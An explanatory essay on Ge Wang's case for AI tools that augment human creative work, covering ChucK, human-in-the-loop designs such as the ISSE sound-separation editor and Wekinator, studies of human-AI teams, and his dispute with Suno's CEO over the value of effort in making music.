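# Ge Wang on AI that augments people rather than replacing them

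## Who Ge Wang is and what he argues

Ge Wang is a musician and computer scientist at Stanford University who builds instruments and programming tools for music. He is an associate professor of music and, by courtesy, of computer science, and works at the Center for Computer Research in Music and Acoustics (CCRMA). He is also a senior fellow and an associate director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), whose profile of him, *Ge Wang*, lists all these posts. Since 2019 he has argued in essays, talks and interviews that engineers should build AI as tools for people to use and learn from, and should be slower to build machines that do things in people's place. He thinks the process of doing some activities matters as much as the result.

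Wang came to AI from computer music. In *The future of computer music*, a 2024 Stanford Engineering podcast episode, he recalled taking up the accordion at seven in China and the electric guitar at about thirteen in the United States. He studied computer science at Duke University and then at Princeton, where his doctoral adviser, Perry Cook, had turned a coffee mug into an instrument that he played like a trumpet. When Wang asked whether this could count as research, Cook said it did.

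Most of what Wang has made since then needs a person to play it. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) dates ChucK, his programming language for sound, from 2003. In 2008 he co-founded the music app company Smule, where he worked until 2013, and designed Ocarina, an app that turns an iPhone into a small flute. The player blows into the microphone, sets the pitch with fingers on the touchscreen and tilts the phone for vibrato. More than ten million people have downloaded the app, which uses ChucK to produce its sound. Also in 2008, he founded the Stanford Laptop Orchestra, an ensemble of more than twenty laptops with human players. Each player sits beside a speaker built from an IKEA salad bowl, so the sound comes from where the player is, as it would with a cello. His book *Artful Design* (2018) is a 488-page comic about what his *Bio (word counted)* calls "design as the art of humanizing technology".

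### The guitarist's question

Wang originally wanted to build an engine that would compose music by itself, which he now calls generative AI for music. He proposed it in his application to graduate school. While driving to Princeton to start his studies in the late summer of 2001, he stopped at a house party in Washington, D.C., where a cover band was playing. *GenAI Art Is the Least Imaginative Use of AI Imaginable* (Wang, 2025) gives the fullest account of what followed. Wang complimented the band to its guitarist, who asked for his story. Wang said he was going to build the most advanced automated composing machine in the world. The guitarist asked, in earnest, "What's the point?"

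Wang had no answer, and said he would let the guitarist know if he found one. He never tried to build the machine. The justifications that came to mind, such as that it would "democratize music-making", seemed to him like hand-waving. Instead he made a programming language, thinking that other people could use it to make music and, if they liked, look for their own answer. On the podcast he contrasted a tool with an "oracle" that produces music on demand.

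A small example shows what the contrast amounts to. This is a complete ChucK program, and it plays two notes:

```
SinOsc s => dac;
440 => s.freq;
0.5::second => now;
660 => s.freq;
1::second => now;
```

The first line creates an oscillator, which makes a plain, steady tone, and connects it to the computer's sound output. The second sets the pitch at 440 hertz, the A to which orchestras tune. The third lets half a second pass while the tone sounds. The last two lines raise the pitch to 660 hertz and hold it for a second, after which the program stops. According to ChucK's *Language Specification : Time*, time advances only when the code moves it forward. So the user has to decide what kind of sound to make, how high, for how long, and what comes after it. If the result sounds dull, the user changes a number and runs the program again.

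Someone using a composing machine does not have to decide any of this. They might ask for a slow piano piece, and the machine would choose the notes, rhythm and length. If they didn't like the piece, they could reject it and ask for another without working out what was wrong with the first.

The line is less sharp than the story makes it sound. The beginners' tutorial for ChucK includes a program that picks a new random pitch between 30 and 1,000 hertz every tenth of a second, and a determined user could presumably write the composing engine of 2001 in ChucK. Wang was not hostile to automation at the time, either. In the abstract of his thesis, *The ChucK Audio Programming Language*, Wang (2008) counts the computer's "potential for fantastical automation" among its attractions for musicians. But the person who runs the random program has still chosen the range of pitches, the speed and the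 kind of sound, and can see and change them in the code. Wang gave up a machine that would make such choices for the user.

The story is also Wang's own recollection from more than twenty years later, and his accounts differ a little. In Stanford HAI's interview *Ge Wang* (2023), he gave what sounds close to an answer when he asked why make a generative engine "when making music yourself is so joyful?" In the 2025 essay, he says he still has no answer that satisfies him. In his thesis abstract, he defends ChucK on other grounds, mainly precise control of time, readable code and quick experimentation. He also says there that a specialised language may give its users different ways of thinking, and he was still praising tools for that in 2023. The anecdote probably explains why the question matters to him, and the thesis is probably the better guide to what he thought he was building.

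### Some terms

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person would otherwise do. The composing machine would have automated composition. Augmentation means using AI to extend what a person can do while the person still does the task. In the 2023 interview with Stanford HAI, Wang described the value of a tool that "augments human effort rather than replaces it". Human agency is a person's power to choose what is done and how. Users keep nearly all of that power with ChucK but almost none with a machine that composes at the press of a button.

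Many systems fall somewhere in between. A design has a human in the loop when a person uses their judgement at chosen steps of an automated process. For example, a composing program might write eight bars, then wait for the user to keep, change or discard them before continuing. In his essay *Humans in the Loop* (Stanford HAI, 2019), Wang proposed that designers think of automation as "the selective inclusion of human participation". He contrasted this with what he calls the Big Red Button, a system that delivers a result at one press and hides how it got there.

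Generative AI models produce text, images or sound, usually from a written prompt. People can use them to augment what they do or to automate it. A saxophonist who practises with a backing track generated by a model is augmenting her playing, while someone who has the same model write and perform the whole song has automated the playing.

### Two arguments for keeping people involved

Wang gives two reasons for preferring augmentation, often in the same essay, and they are easy to run together.

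The performance argument is that human participation makes an AI system work better. In the 2019 essay for Stanford HAI, he wrote of human-in-the-loop designs that "they often enable more powerful systems, not less." He reasons that a person can always defer to the machine, so a hybrid should do no worse than full automation, and it will do better wherever the person notices something the machine misses. This assumes that people know when to defer. A user who overrules a machine that was right makes the result worse, so the hybrid's performance has to be measured against full automation for each task.

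Wang's process argument is that doing certain things oneself has value whatever the quality of the result. "We often value the process", he wrote in the same essay, noting that people who enjoy ready-made dishes still like to cook from raw ingredients. Recordings have given almost everyone access to great performances, and people still sing and play for themselves. By 2025 Wang had put the point more strongly, writing "It is the path" about the process of making art.

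The two arguments lead to different conclusions once the machine is good enough. If a program composed better music than any of its users could, with or without their help, the performance argument for involving them would fail. The process argument would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the program being bad. But it doesn't apply to tasks that nobody wants to do. Few people value the experience of filling in tax forms, so the only reasons to keep a person involved are that the forms come out better or that someone has to answer for them.

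Wang accepts a limit of this sort. He wrote in 2019 that people care mostly about cost, speed and safety in manufacturing, clerical work and driving. On the Stanford Engineering podcast, he said that if he could snap his fingers and have AI produce tools against climate change, or wider access to housing, food, sanitation and education, he might well do it. He said he would be much more hesitant with human creativity and other things that people value as experiences, and he included education among them. His two remarks about education are compatible if he wants AI to get more people into a classroom and then leave them to do the learning.

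One of his ideas does not fit neatly into any of these arguments. He often says that people discover what they mean to say only while making something, as a writer works out a book by writing it. If so, a machine that goes straight from someone's first idea to a finished piece will produce a different piece from the one that person would have arrived at. This resembles the performance argument because it is a claim about results, but his complaint is that the piece is no longer fully the person's own, and that would hold even if listeners preferred the machine's version.

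### His statements since 2019

Wang has made his case mostly in short public pieces, and the main ones run as follows.

- October 2019: HAI published *Humans in the Loop*. In the same month he gave a keynote with the artist Stephanie Dinkins at an HAI conference on AI ethics, policy and governance.
- February 2022: he took the essay's subject to the institute's seminar. The abstract in Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Ge Wang* (2022) speaks of finding a balance, in each situation, "between automation and meaningful human interaction".
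- October and November 2023: he and his HAI colleague Vanessa Parli began an online discussion series, later called OffScript, which reached a fifth episode in September 2024. In the November interview, as a new associate director, he said that he wanted the institute to question its own premises.
- 2024: he appeared on the Stanford Engineering podcast and, in November, on The Vergecast's *Making human music in an AI world* (2024), where the talk was of how people can use AI without giving in to it.
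- January 2025: HAI published his essay on generative AI in art, which takes the song generator Suno as its main target.
- May 2025: he spoke at MIT. The abstract, in MIT Media Lab's *What Do We (Really) Want from AI?* (2025), draws on his Stanford course "Music and AI", in which students build things with AI and examine what they have built.
- January 2026: Feng (2026), in *Counterpoints*, a column in the student newspaper *The Stanford Daily*, reported a conversation in which he said, "A good tool asks something of you", and named time, practice and patience. He had also begun a book about education and the sublime, his word for the stillness that comes at the end of a hard climb or a long preparation.

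Over these years his emphasis moved from how to design AI tools to what people want from AI. The 2019 essay is largely practical advice and ends with the broader question of how people want to live with intelligent machines. In 2023 that question became his main subject, as the titles of the talks listed on the website for his book, Artful Design, show. "Humans in the Loop" recurs from early 2019 until October 2022, and thirteen of his appearances in 2023 are titled some version of "What Do We (Really) Want?" He had already used that title for a keynote in October 2019, so he had been raising both themes from the beginning and only the emphasis changed.

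The abstract for his November 2023 talk at the Stanford Humanities Center's *What do We (Really) Want From AI?* suggests why his emphasis shifted. It refers to the "astoundingly competent AI tools" of the preceding months. Wang does not spell out the connection, but competent tools make the performance argument harder to defend, and he hardly uses it in the 2025 essay. The tone of his process argument also changed. In 2019 he wrote mostly about the joy of making things, but by 2025 he was defending the frustration too. In the conversation with Feng, he said that "what makes life interesting are the hard things."

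Wang draws the same contrast between tools and oracles in the 2019 essay, in the 2024 podcast and, in nearly the same words, in the abstracts of the 2023 and 2025 talks. He has also remained willing to work with AI. He lists a 2024 paper on interactive AI tools for ChucK, and his website shows him teaching "Music and AI" again in winter 2026. When the podcast's host asked whether the AI revolution had changed his approach to his projects, he said that in a way he did not think it had, though it had raised a lot more questions.

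## Tools that keep a person in the loop

Wang's fullest practical advice is in "Humans in the Loop", his 2019 essay for Stanford HAI. He introduces the Big Red Button there with the example of style transfer, in which a neural network repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* works well with a photo of a cat, but Munch's *The Scream* is a poor match for a holiday snapshot because it leaves a happy couple standing in front of what looks like a river of lava. Wang finds the copying of style impressive but says that it does not address what either picture means.

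He finds three faults in systems like this. A user who dislikes the result has to start over with a different input or modify the system. The user can adjust little along the way, and so can't ask for a bit less Van Gogh or mix two painters. And the button takes away the process of making the picture. A designer can fix the lack of control by adding controls. But few people take up painting to adjust style settings, so restoring the process is harder. It depends on whether the steps left to the person are ones they wanted to do.

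In selective inclusion, Wang's remedy, the designer asks at which steps a person's judgement would improve the result or the experience of getting it. He says designers should value human agency, which for him includes taste and preference as well as judgement. They should break a task into steps so that a person can intervene between them, which he calls granularity. They should build tools that people can learn to use, and avoid oracles that give the right answer but no explanation. He adds a principle from *Artful Design*, that every new situation has its own balance between automation and interaction. This is sensible, but the designer still has to work out where the balance lies and how to tell when they have found it.

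One of Wang's students proposed a program that would translate legal documents into plainer language, with a single slider for the amount of jargon. One end would return the original and the other a very colloquial version. Suppose a lease makes the tenant "indemnify the lessor against third-party claims arising from the lessee's use of the premises". The colloquial version might be "if someone sues your landlord, you pay", which leaves out the limit to claims arising from the tenant's use of the place. A reader who saw only that version couldn't notice the omission, but by moving the slider back they could find where the limit disappeared and learn something about legal language as well. If they always left the slider at the plain end, they would be using the program as a Big Red Button. The slider was only a proposal, and Wang reports no trial of it.

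### Painting on a recording

Wang's main technical example is the Interactive Source Separation Editor (ISSE), which his doctoral student Nicholas Bryan built to separate a finished recording into its sources, such as a voice and a guitar. Bryan explained and tested the method in *Interactive Sound Source Separation* (2014).

The user sees a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time running across and frequency running upwards. The computer treats the picture as a table of numbers, V, and tries to rebuild it from two sets of parts:

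V ≈ W₁H₁ + W₂H₂

Each column of W₁ is a template for a sound that the first source makes, such as one note of the voice, and H₁ records how strongly each template sounds at each moment. W₂ and H₂ do the same for the second source. The algorithm uses these matrices to estimate what share of the recorded sound at each time and frequency comes from the source the user wants, and it keeps only that share. Bryan used a probabilistic version of this method.

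Many different sets of templates can rebuild the same picture, and the formula doesn't determine which templates belong to the voice. The algorithm can be trained on separate recordings of each source, but a musician who wants to remix an old song rarely has those. In ISSE, the user supplies the missing information by painting roughly over places where one source is prominent. The algorithm separates the recording again with these marks as constraints, and the user listens to both outputs and paints over whatever ended up in the wrong one. In one example, a phone rings while someone is talking. Bryan marked one overtone of one ring, and the algorithm applied the correction to the rest of the ringing.

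He measured the results mainly by signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), which compares the energy of the wanted sound with the energy of everything wrong in the output:

SDR = 10 log₁₀ (energy of the target ÷ energy of the errors)

At 0 decibels (dB) the target and the errors have equal energy, and at 10 dB the target has ten times as much. In the phone example, the marks raised the score from 6.5 to 28.4 dB.

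A harder test was to extract the vocals from four rock and pop songs in thirty minutes. Bryan compared ISSE with earlier methods by Lefèvre and colleagues and by Durrieu and colleagues. He also included his own algorithm without user input, and an "ideal mask" that uses the original separate tracks to show roughly the best score this type of method can reach.

| SDR in dB | No user input | Lefèvre | Durrieu | ISSE | Ideal mask |
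|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song 1 | −0.8 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Song 2 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 11.1 | 13.4 |
| Song 3 | −0.2 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 11.5 |
| Song 4 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 12.5 |

ISSE did best on every song. But Lefèvre's and Durrieu's methods also rely on guidance from a user, and Bryan says that nobody would use the version without input in practice. So this test does little to support Wang's statement in the 2019 essay that the tool "outperformed its fully automated rivals". Better support comes from a 2013 evaluation campaign that compared fifteen algorithms from research groups on the same professionally produced songs. ISSE had the best SDR in 16 of the 24 separation tasks that Bryan attempted, and the next best algorithm had it in 4. But Bryan doesn't say which of the other algorithms were fully automatic, and not every group attempted every task.

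Bryan also tested whether other people could use ISSE, recruiting ten through a mailing list at CCRMA, Wang's research centre. They averaged about twelve years of musical training but had never used the system. After watching a five-minute video, they had ten minutes to work on each of five recordings. On four of the five, their average score was more than 5 dB above the algorithm's score without user input. Bryan, who had spent hundreds of hours with the system, outscored nearly all of them, though a few beat him on some recordings. Nearly all the participants said the hardest part was connecting what they heard with what they saw.

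He acknowledged that ISSE needs a user and achieves "zero separation" without one. For complicated recordings, he often ran the algorithm hundreds or thousands of times before he was satisfied.

### Sound separation since ISSE

Automatic systems now learn from songs whose separate tracks are available. In *SubRoformer*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested one that split fifty songs into vocals, bass, drums and everything else. It averaged 10.63 dB, or 11.59 dB after training on 500 extra songs. ISSE averaged 9.0 dB in the vocal test. The songs and scoring differ, so these figures can't rank the two systems, but the new one reaches scores in that range without half an hour of painting. For the standard parts of a pop song, there is now little reason to prefer ISSE on performance.

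Meta's SAM Audio gives users back some control. They can type what to extract, click on an object in a video, or mark the time spans in which the sound occurs. In *SAM Audio*, Shi, Tjandra and colleagues (2025) had listeners rate the results from 1 to 5. On professionally recorded instruments, the system scored 4.45, against 4.28 for the best commercial system they tested. For general sounds such as a barking dog, adding time spans marked by people to the text raised the rating from 3.32 to 4.04. For musical instruments in everyday recordings, it raised the rating only from 3.78 to 3.88, and spans without text scored just 2.20. This makes sense, since instruments in a song mostly play at the same time, so knowing when the guitar plays does little to distinguish it from the bass.

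Shi and colleagues then had a model predict the time spans from the text. For general sounds, the predicted spans raised the rating by 0.53, compared with 0.72 for the human ones. The ratings come from separate comparisons, so the difference is approximate, but most of the benefit seems to remain when no one marks the spans. SAM Audio now predicts them by default. Bryan had earlier suggested computing the marks automatically as future work, so that one could "keep our exact separation algorithm, but just replace the user."

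*User-guided Generative Source Separation* (Wen, Kim and Smaragdis, 2025) also brings painting into a neural system. It cites ISSE as the model for a control that lets the user paint over the wanted instrument and hum or play its melody. The system averaged 10.46 dB with both kinds of guidance, 10.09 dB with painting alone and 9.60 dB with the melody alone. However, the researchers simulated the painting by blurring the correct answer and deleting 40% of the patches. A real user doesn't start from the correct answer, so it is hard to know how well hand-drawn marks would work.

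Users of ISSE heard things that the algorithm missed and decided what to extract, for instance whether the drums and bass should count as one source or two. Wang relied on the first ability in 2019 when he called humans "the reigning champions" at picking out a bass note or a familiar voice, but machines now do much of this work. SAM Audio still needs someone to decide what to extract, though a typed phrase is often enough. The example therefore supports Wang's principle about human preference better than it supports his claim about performance.

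### Can a hybrid do worse than the machine?

Bryan's thesis already contains Wang's claim that a hybrid can do no worse than full automation. Bryan reasoned that users can switch the interaction off if it makes the result worse. This reasoning is an odd fit for ISSE, which separates nothing when the interaction is off.

The argument holds for a user who always knows when to defer. How well anyone else does depends on which of the machine's answers they override. Suppose an AI answers 90% of questions correctly and a person answers 70% correctly. If the person overrides some of the AI's answers, the accuracy of the two together is

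a + q(p − m)

where a is the AI's overall accuracy, q is the share of answers that the person overrides, and p and m are the person's and the AI's accuracy on those particular answers. The table assumes that the person is right 70% of the time on whichever answers they override.

| What the person overrides | AI's accuracy on those answers | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 90% |
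| A random 20% | 90% | 86% |
| 20%, including every AI error | 50% | 94% |
| Only the AI's errors | 0% | 97% |

A person who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve on its results, but only by picking out answers on which the AI is right less than 70% of the time. Even 97% may be optimistic, because questions the AI gets wrong may be hard for people too. If the person got only 40% of those right, the two together would get 94% right.

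Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. That small loss contradicts the "no worse" claim as a description of typical systems.

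The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments included both cases. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying images of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023, so adding a person probably now lowers performance on more tasks.

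Creative work may be different. In tasks where people chose among fixed options, the combination lost 0.27 standard deviations. In tasks where they created something open-ended, it gained 0.19. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain itself is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. This gives Wang limited support, since most of his examples involve making things.

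In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is a crude way to include people. Wang wants designers to choose the steps at which a person comes in. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance like this, and their average gain of 0.22 was far too uncertain to support a conclusion. The experiments also bear on Wang's complaint about oracles, because explaining the AI's answer to people made no significant difference to how well they did with it. Explanations may still be worth having for other reasons.

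Sound is a favourable case for Wang, because the user can hear whether a correction helped and undo it if it didn't, whereas someone judging a hotel review gets no such feedback. *Neural Speech Extraction with Human Feedback* (Itani, Graves and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts one speaker's voice from a recording of several people. A user marks the stretches that sound wrong, and a second network repairs only those. Ten people marked 200 clips, and the average score on a variant of signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR) rose from −0.55 to 4.79 dB. Twelve other people rated the sound quality, and their average rating rose from 2.10 to 2.70. In a separate test with simulated marks, simply running the automatic system a second time lowered the score from 12.18 to 9.25 dB. The researchers chose clips with poor automatic results for the human test, so they measured what people can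 add when the system has mostly failed. On clips that the system already handles well, people would have less to fix and more chances to make the result worse.

### Wekinator, ChAI and the course

Wang's other main example in 2019 is Wekinator, a program by the computer scientist and musician Rebecca Fiebrink for interactive machine learning, in which the user trains a model by giving it examples, trying the result and adding more examples where it goes wrong. Suppose a guitarist wants to control an effect by opening her mouth. A camera turns her face into numbers, and she needs a rule that turns those numbers into a setting for the effect. In ChucK, the core of the program might look like this:

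```
Wekinator wek;
wek.add( mouthClosed, effectOff );
wek.add( mouthOpen, effectFull );
wek.train();
wek.predict( mouthNow, effectNow );
```

The two middle `wek.add` lines each pair a facial position with the setting she wants for it. After training, the model estimates a setting for every position in between. If a half-open mouth gives too strong an effect, she adds an example with a weaker one and trains again. Wang notes that Wekinator uses a neural network with a single layer, which is enough because the person judges the results and corrects them with new examples.

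This example supports Wang's view better than ISSE does. The correct result of separating a vocal is the original vocal track, and a machine can learn from thousands of such tracks until it no longer needs a person's help. But the right setting for a half-open mouth is whatever the guitarist likes, and she may only find that out by trying a few. A stronger model could predict her preference sooner, but she would still have to decide whether she liked the result.

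Wekinator is now part of ChAI, a set of machine-learning tools for ChucK. Li and Wang (2024), in *ChAI => Interactive AI Tools in ChucK*, chose old and simple methods that can learn from a few examples while the user waits. They present ChAI as an alternative to generative AI, although one of its tools, a hidden Markov model, learns from example sequences and generates new melodies or drum patterns. Unlike a prompt-based generator, this tool lets the user pick the training examples and retrain the model in the middle of a performance.

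Students used an early version of ChAI in Wang's course "Music and AI" in early 2023. Celeste Betancur used it in *Pandora's Dream*, a performance system in which she writes code live on stage and trains models on sound as she goes, with training taking from milliseconds to a few seconds. At a Stanford concert that June, the performer controlled twelve laptops and 124 phones belonging to the audience. In another project, a guitarist controlled a wah effect with the mouth and bent the pitch by tilting the head. Li and Wang cheerfully say that they do not claim it solves any problem. A third project matched incoming music to fragments of recorded dance to animate a figure, sometimes awkwardly. The software chooses the dance steps and the user mainly supplies the music, so this project is closer to automation than the other two.

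One of the course's written assignments asked students to try music generators, imagine a world in which everyone used them, and write 500 words on how much they would want to live in it. They could use ChatGPT as long as the viewpoint was their own. One student, who had worked on getting machine-learning models to beat benchmarks, wrote that the class had made her ask why she was in the field at all.

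Li and Wang call the student projects a "holistic evaluation" of ChAI. The projects show that students can make varied and playful things with it. But Li and Wang chose which projects to present, quoted one appreciative student, and did not measure what the class learned or how much control students felt they had. They say that the students "were never treated as test subjects", which is a reasonable way to run a course. A test of whether ChAI helps people more than a prompt-based generator does would give one tool to each of two comparable groups, with the same assignments, and set out beforehand how to weigh the finished pieces against what the students got out of making them.

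## Suno and the value of effort

Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, sells roughly the machine that Wang described to the guitarist in 2001. A user types a description and gets back a song with lyrics, singing and instruments. WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, and a colleague making a track without playing any instruments. They typed a few words (Afrobeat, flute, drums, 90 beats per minute), got a catchy rhythm and refined it with editing tools.

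In *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Shulman explained how Suno turns a prompt into a song. If the prompt is "upbeat '90s hip-hop track about a road trip", a language model writes lyrics about a road trip, and Suno expands "'90s hip-hop" into more detailed style cues. Suno's own model then turns the lyrics and cues into sound. Its engineers gave the model no musical rules, such as Western music's use of twelve notes, because they thought rules would limit what it could produce. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026), Suno makes two versions of every song and learns from which one the user prefers.

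In January 2025 Shulman told another podcast, The Twenty Minute VC, that most people "don't enjoy the majority of the time they spend making music". He meant that mastering an instrument or production software takes a lot of practice. He also said that taste would matter more and more in art and skill much less, according to Complete Music Update's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman says making music sucks, skill doesn’t matter* (2025). The word "sucks" is the headline writer's. Musicians were furious. On 13 January Shulman posted that he had expressed the idea badly and had not meant to discourage anyone from learning music, according to Mixmag's *CEO of AI music app Suno criticised over claims* (2025).

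Wang published his reply eleven days later and did not mention the correction. Shulman has since repeated his regret, and Music In Africa's *Suno CEO revises comments on music creation, outlines AI platform plans* quotes him telling Billboard, "I really wish I had chosen different words." He told the Associated Press that perfecting a piece takes a lot of repetition, and that not all of those minutes are the most enjoyable. Wang would agree, since he called the original remark "partially based on truth", but the two disagree about whether people should want to get rid of the unpleasant minutes.

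### Wang's reply

Wang begins with activities that people choose even though they are often unpleasant. Musicians spend far longer in practice rooms than on stage, gamers pick punishingly difficult games, and hikers put up with blisters and mosquitos. So disliking most of the time spent on an activity doesn't show that people would be better off without that time. This is enough to answer Shulman's original remark.

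Wang then makes the stronger claim that the difficulty is often what makes the activity fulfilling. He compares Suno to a company that tells mountaineers how unpleasant climbing is while selling helicopter tickets to the summit. The comparison works for people who wanted to climb, but a passenger who only wanted the view has lost nothing. Even climbers don't want every difficulty, which is why they buy boots that prevent blisters. Similarly, few guitarists find playing less fulfilling because they use an electronic tuner.

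Wang needs a way to tell which difficulties are worth keeping. In his January 2026 conversation with Feng, he spoke of "virtuous labor", meaning kinds of work that are vital to do, but he gave no test for it. He hints at one in the 2025 essay, where he says that friction can leave people with a deeper understanding of how a thing works and of what they are capable of. By that standard, tuning by ear is worth the trouble for a beginning violinist, but probably not for a guitarist mid-concert.

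Wang then argues that people find out what they mean by making something. His example is Nick Shaheed, a doctoral student at CCRMA, who says that he starts a piece with only the seed of an idea and that the trying and tweaking are "the bricks" that form it. Shaheed also introduced him to a 1966 line by the composer John Cage, who wrote that people need a computer that "increases the work for us to do" instead of saving labour.

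Wang's course gives an idea of what such a computer might be for. He asks students to build "useless things that are interesting to you", and a student named Matt built a program that uses AI to detect seductive glances and plays cheesy saxophone music in response. Nobody needed the program, so none of the work on it was necessary. Matt wrote that it was nice to make something just for the sake of making it, and for a grade.

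Wang compares skipping the process to "playing" a hard video game by sitting on the couch and telling another person, who holds the controller, roughly what to do. He grants that this might be enjoyable but says it would be a fundamentally different experience. He concludes that Suno is creating "a new generation of consumers". He says that prompting will be a new "muscle" but that others will atrophy.

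These last claims are predictions that don't follow from the earlier steps. Even if struggling with an instrument is valuable, Suno's users could still do it at weekends. Football managers are also a difficult case for the game-controller comparison, because they never touch the ball during a match but still have a demanding craft. Whether prompting can become a craft depends on how much there is to decide and learn.

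### Chores and crafts

In his finger-snap thought experiment, Wang was inclined to let AI widen access to things like food and housing, but hesitated over creativity and learning. This sounds like a division between kinds of activity, which is hard to draw because the same activity can be a chore or a craft. Cooking, for example, varies in this way from person to person, and even from day to day, as Wang said of his own cooking on Stanford Engineering's podcast.

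Music varies in the same way. Jarosław Kapuściński, who teaches composition at Stanford, told Xu (2026), in *The Unforgotten*, that there is "a joy in the pain of creation", but that not all music needs to be refined, such as background music in elevators. A building manager who needs elevator music can reasonably treat it as a chore, though it is a craft and a source of income for the composer who writes it.

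The line can be consistent if each person draws it for themselves, on each occasion. Wang comes close to saying this. He writes of AI art that "there should be room for that, too", and asks for the same room for people who want to labour "unenjoyably, illogically" at expressing themselves. On this reading, he objects to Suno only insofar as it crowds out people who want to work that way.

Letting individuals choose what to hand over to AI doesn't settle everything, though. The building manager's choice can cost the composer a commission. Learners may also choose badly, because someone who finds scales or essays a chore may not discover what they were for until years later. To object when a student has AI write an essay, Wang needs evidence that the student loses something, since he can't appeal to what the student enjoys.

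### Does effort add meaning?

Some musicians connect effort with ownership. *Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation* (2025) describes musicians working with Rhapsody Refiner, an AI tool for varying their music. They often regarded the resulting song as their own and pointed to the effort they had put into shaping it. One said they would "genuinely feel bad" about passing off AI work as theirs. The researchers advise that tools meant to support ownership should require effort, but add that not every musician will care about it.

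The practising musicians who helped design an AI tool in *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design* (2025) also wanted full control over the final decisions and were less interested in automation. Both studies concern music, but they rely on what musicians said, and neither compares people who put in more effort with people who put in less. The musicians in the second study spoke of a "lifetime of perfecting a craft", so they were likely to agree with Wang from the start.

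Suno's hobbyists may care less, but they too seem to want to put something of themselves into a song. Suno's Voices feature lets paying subscribers record their own voice and use it in songs. Shulman (2026) wrote in *Suno v5.5* that users had requested it more than any other feature. He told the Sequoia podcast that people get much more attached to a song when they hear themselves in it.

Still, the attachment may come more from making choices than from difficulty. *Amuse* (2024) tested an AI songwriting assistant that suggests chords in response to a picture, a text or a sound. Songwriters rated the process as more controllable with the assistant (5.80 on average) than in the comparison condition (4.40; p = 0.036). The ratings are self-reported and measure control, not meaning. But if help with the chords made songwriters feel more in control, making a task easier need not make it less theirs.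 That would support the tools Wang recommended in 2019 more than his later defence of frustration.

### Does making shape the content?

Shaheed says that without the work his music would be "very different (and probably, worse)". It would almost certainly be different. Someone writing a song about a road trip has to decide who was in the car, where they were going and whether they got there, while someone who types "road trip" leaves all of this to the language model. Shulman said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that the model will probably get it wrong, because the prompt contains too little information, and that the user can then try again. But by then the user is correcting an existing story, and may settle for a decent one about a breakdown in Nevada and never ask why their own trip mattered to them.

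An odd suggestion could also lead to an idea that the user would not have had alone. In the *Amuse* study, songwriters rated their exploration of ideas at 6.10 with the assistant and 4.40 without it. Kapuściński had a similar experience with early computer animation, which let him try a musical motif against a moving image and develop the two together. He called this "a revelation". He still did the experimenting himself, but the software made it faster.

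The ratings and the recollections of two composers suggest that the effect depends on when the AI contributes. Someone who accepts a suggested chord still has most of the song to decide, whereas a first draft from Suno is already a complete song. Neither source shows whether the finished pieces were better, or closer to what the person meant.

### Does delegation weaken skill?

The experimental evidence here doesn't concern music. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which some people solved problems with AI help that the researchers later took away. The earlier experiments used mathematics, and a later one used reading comprehension. After the researchers excluded 33 people who failed an attention check or a pretest problem, the reading experiment had 85 people with AI help and 83 without. On the last three problems, which everyone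 did alone, the group that had used AI solved 76% and the other group solved 89%.

The AI group also skipped more problems, 8% on average, which the researchers take as a sign of reduced persistence. If a skipped problem counts as unsolved, skipping explains at most 8 points of the 13-percentage-point gap between the groups, and the rest must come from wrong answers. Some people may have answered carelessly because they had stopped trying. Others may have done worse because they had practised less on the earlier problems, or because losing the help halfway through disrupted their work.

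This supports Wang's worry about motivation better than his metaphor of atrophy. Muscles atrophy over weeks of disuse, but the experiment measured people right after the help stopped, so it doesn't show whether they would have recovered by the next day.

The metaphor also fits only some of Suno's users. A pianist who lets Suno write her accompaniments may get worse at writing them. Someone who has never played has no such skill to lose, but Suno could make them more or less likely to take up an instrument. Shulman compares an hour on Suno with an hour of doomscrolling, while Wang compares it with an hour of practice. If Shulman is right about what people would otherwise be doing, they lose little skill by using Suno, though a teenager who would have learned the guitar could lose a great deal.

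### Is prompting a process?

Shulman says that Suno's users are makers. He told the Sequoia podcast that on any given day 90% of them create something, mostly for fun and not to use elsewhere. He gives the same example as Wang, that people like to cook although they could get a better meal at a restaurant. Typing a single prompt, however, seems closer to ordering a meal than to cooking one. Both men value the process of making something, but they disagree about whether Suno offers it.

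But Suno's controls have improved since Wang's essay. Shulman (2026) writes in *Introducing v6* that with the models released in September 2026, users can change one section of a song and keep the rest, replace a single word of the lyrics, or isolate a guitar riff and build a beat around it. They can also start from a voice memo, an image or a video. These features largely address Wang's 2019 complaints about how little control a Big Red Button gives, but not his complaint that it takes away the process.

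Someone who makes thirty such changes goes through a process of listening to each result, judging it and describing the next change. This process teaches less about how music works than writing a program in ChucK does. If a user asks for a sadder chorus, the model might change the chords, the tempo or the singer, and the user has to work out by ear what made the difference. A curious user could learn a lot this way, but it's possible to get the chorus without learning any of it.

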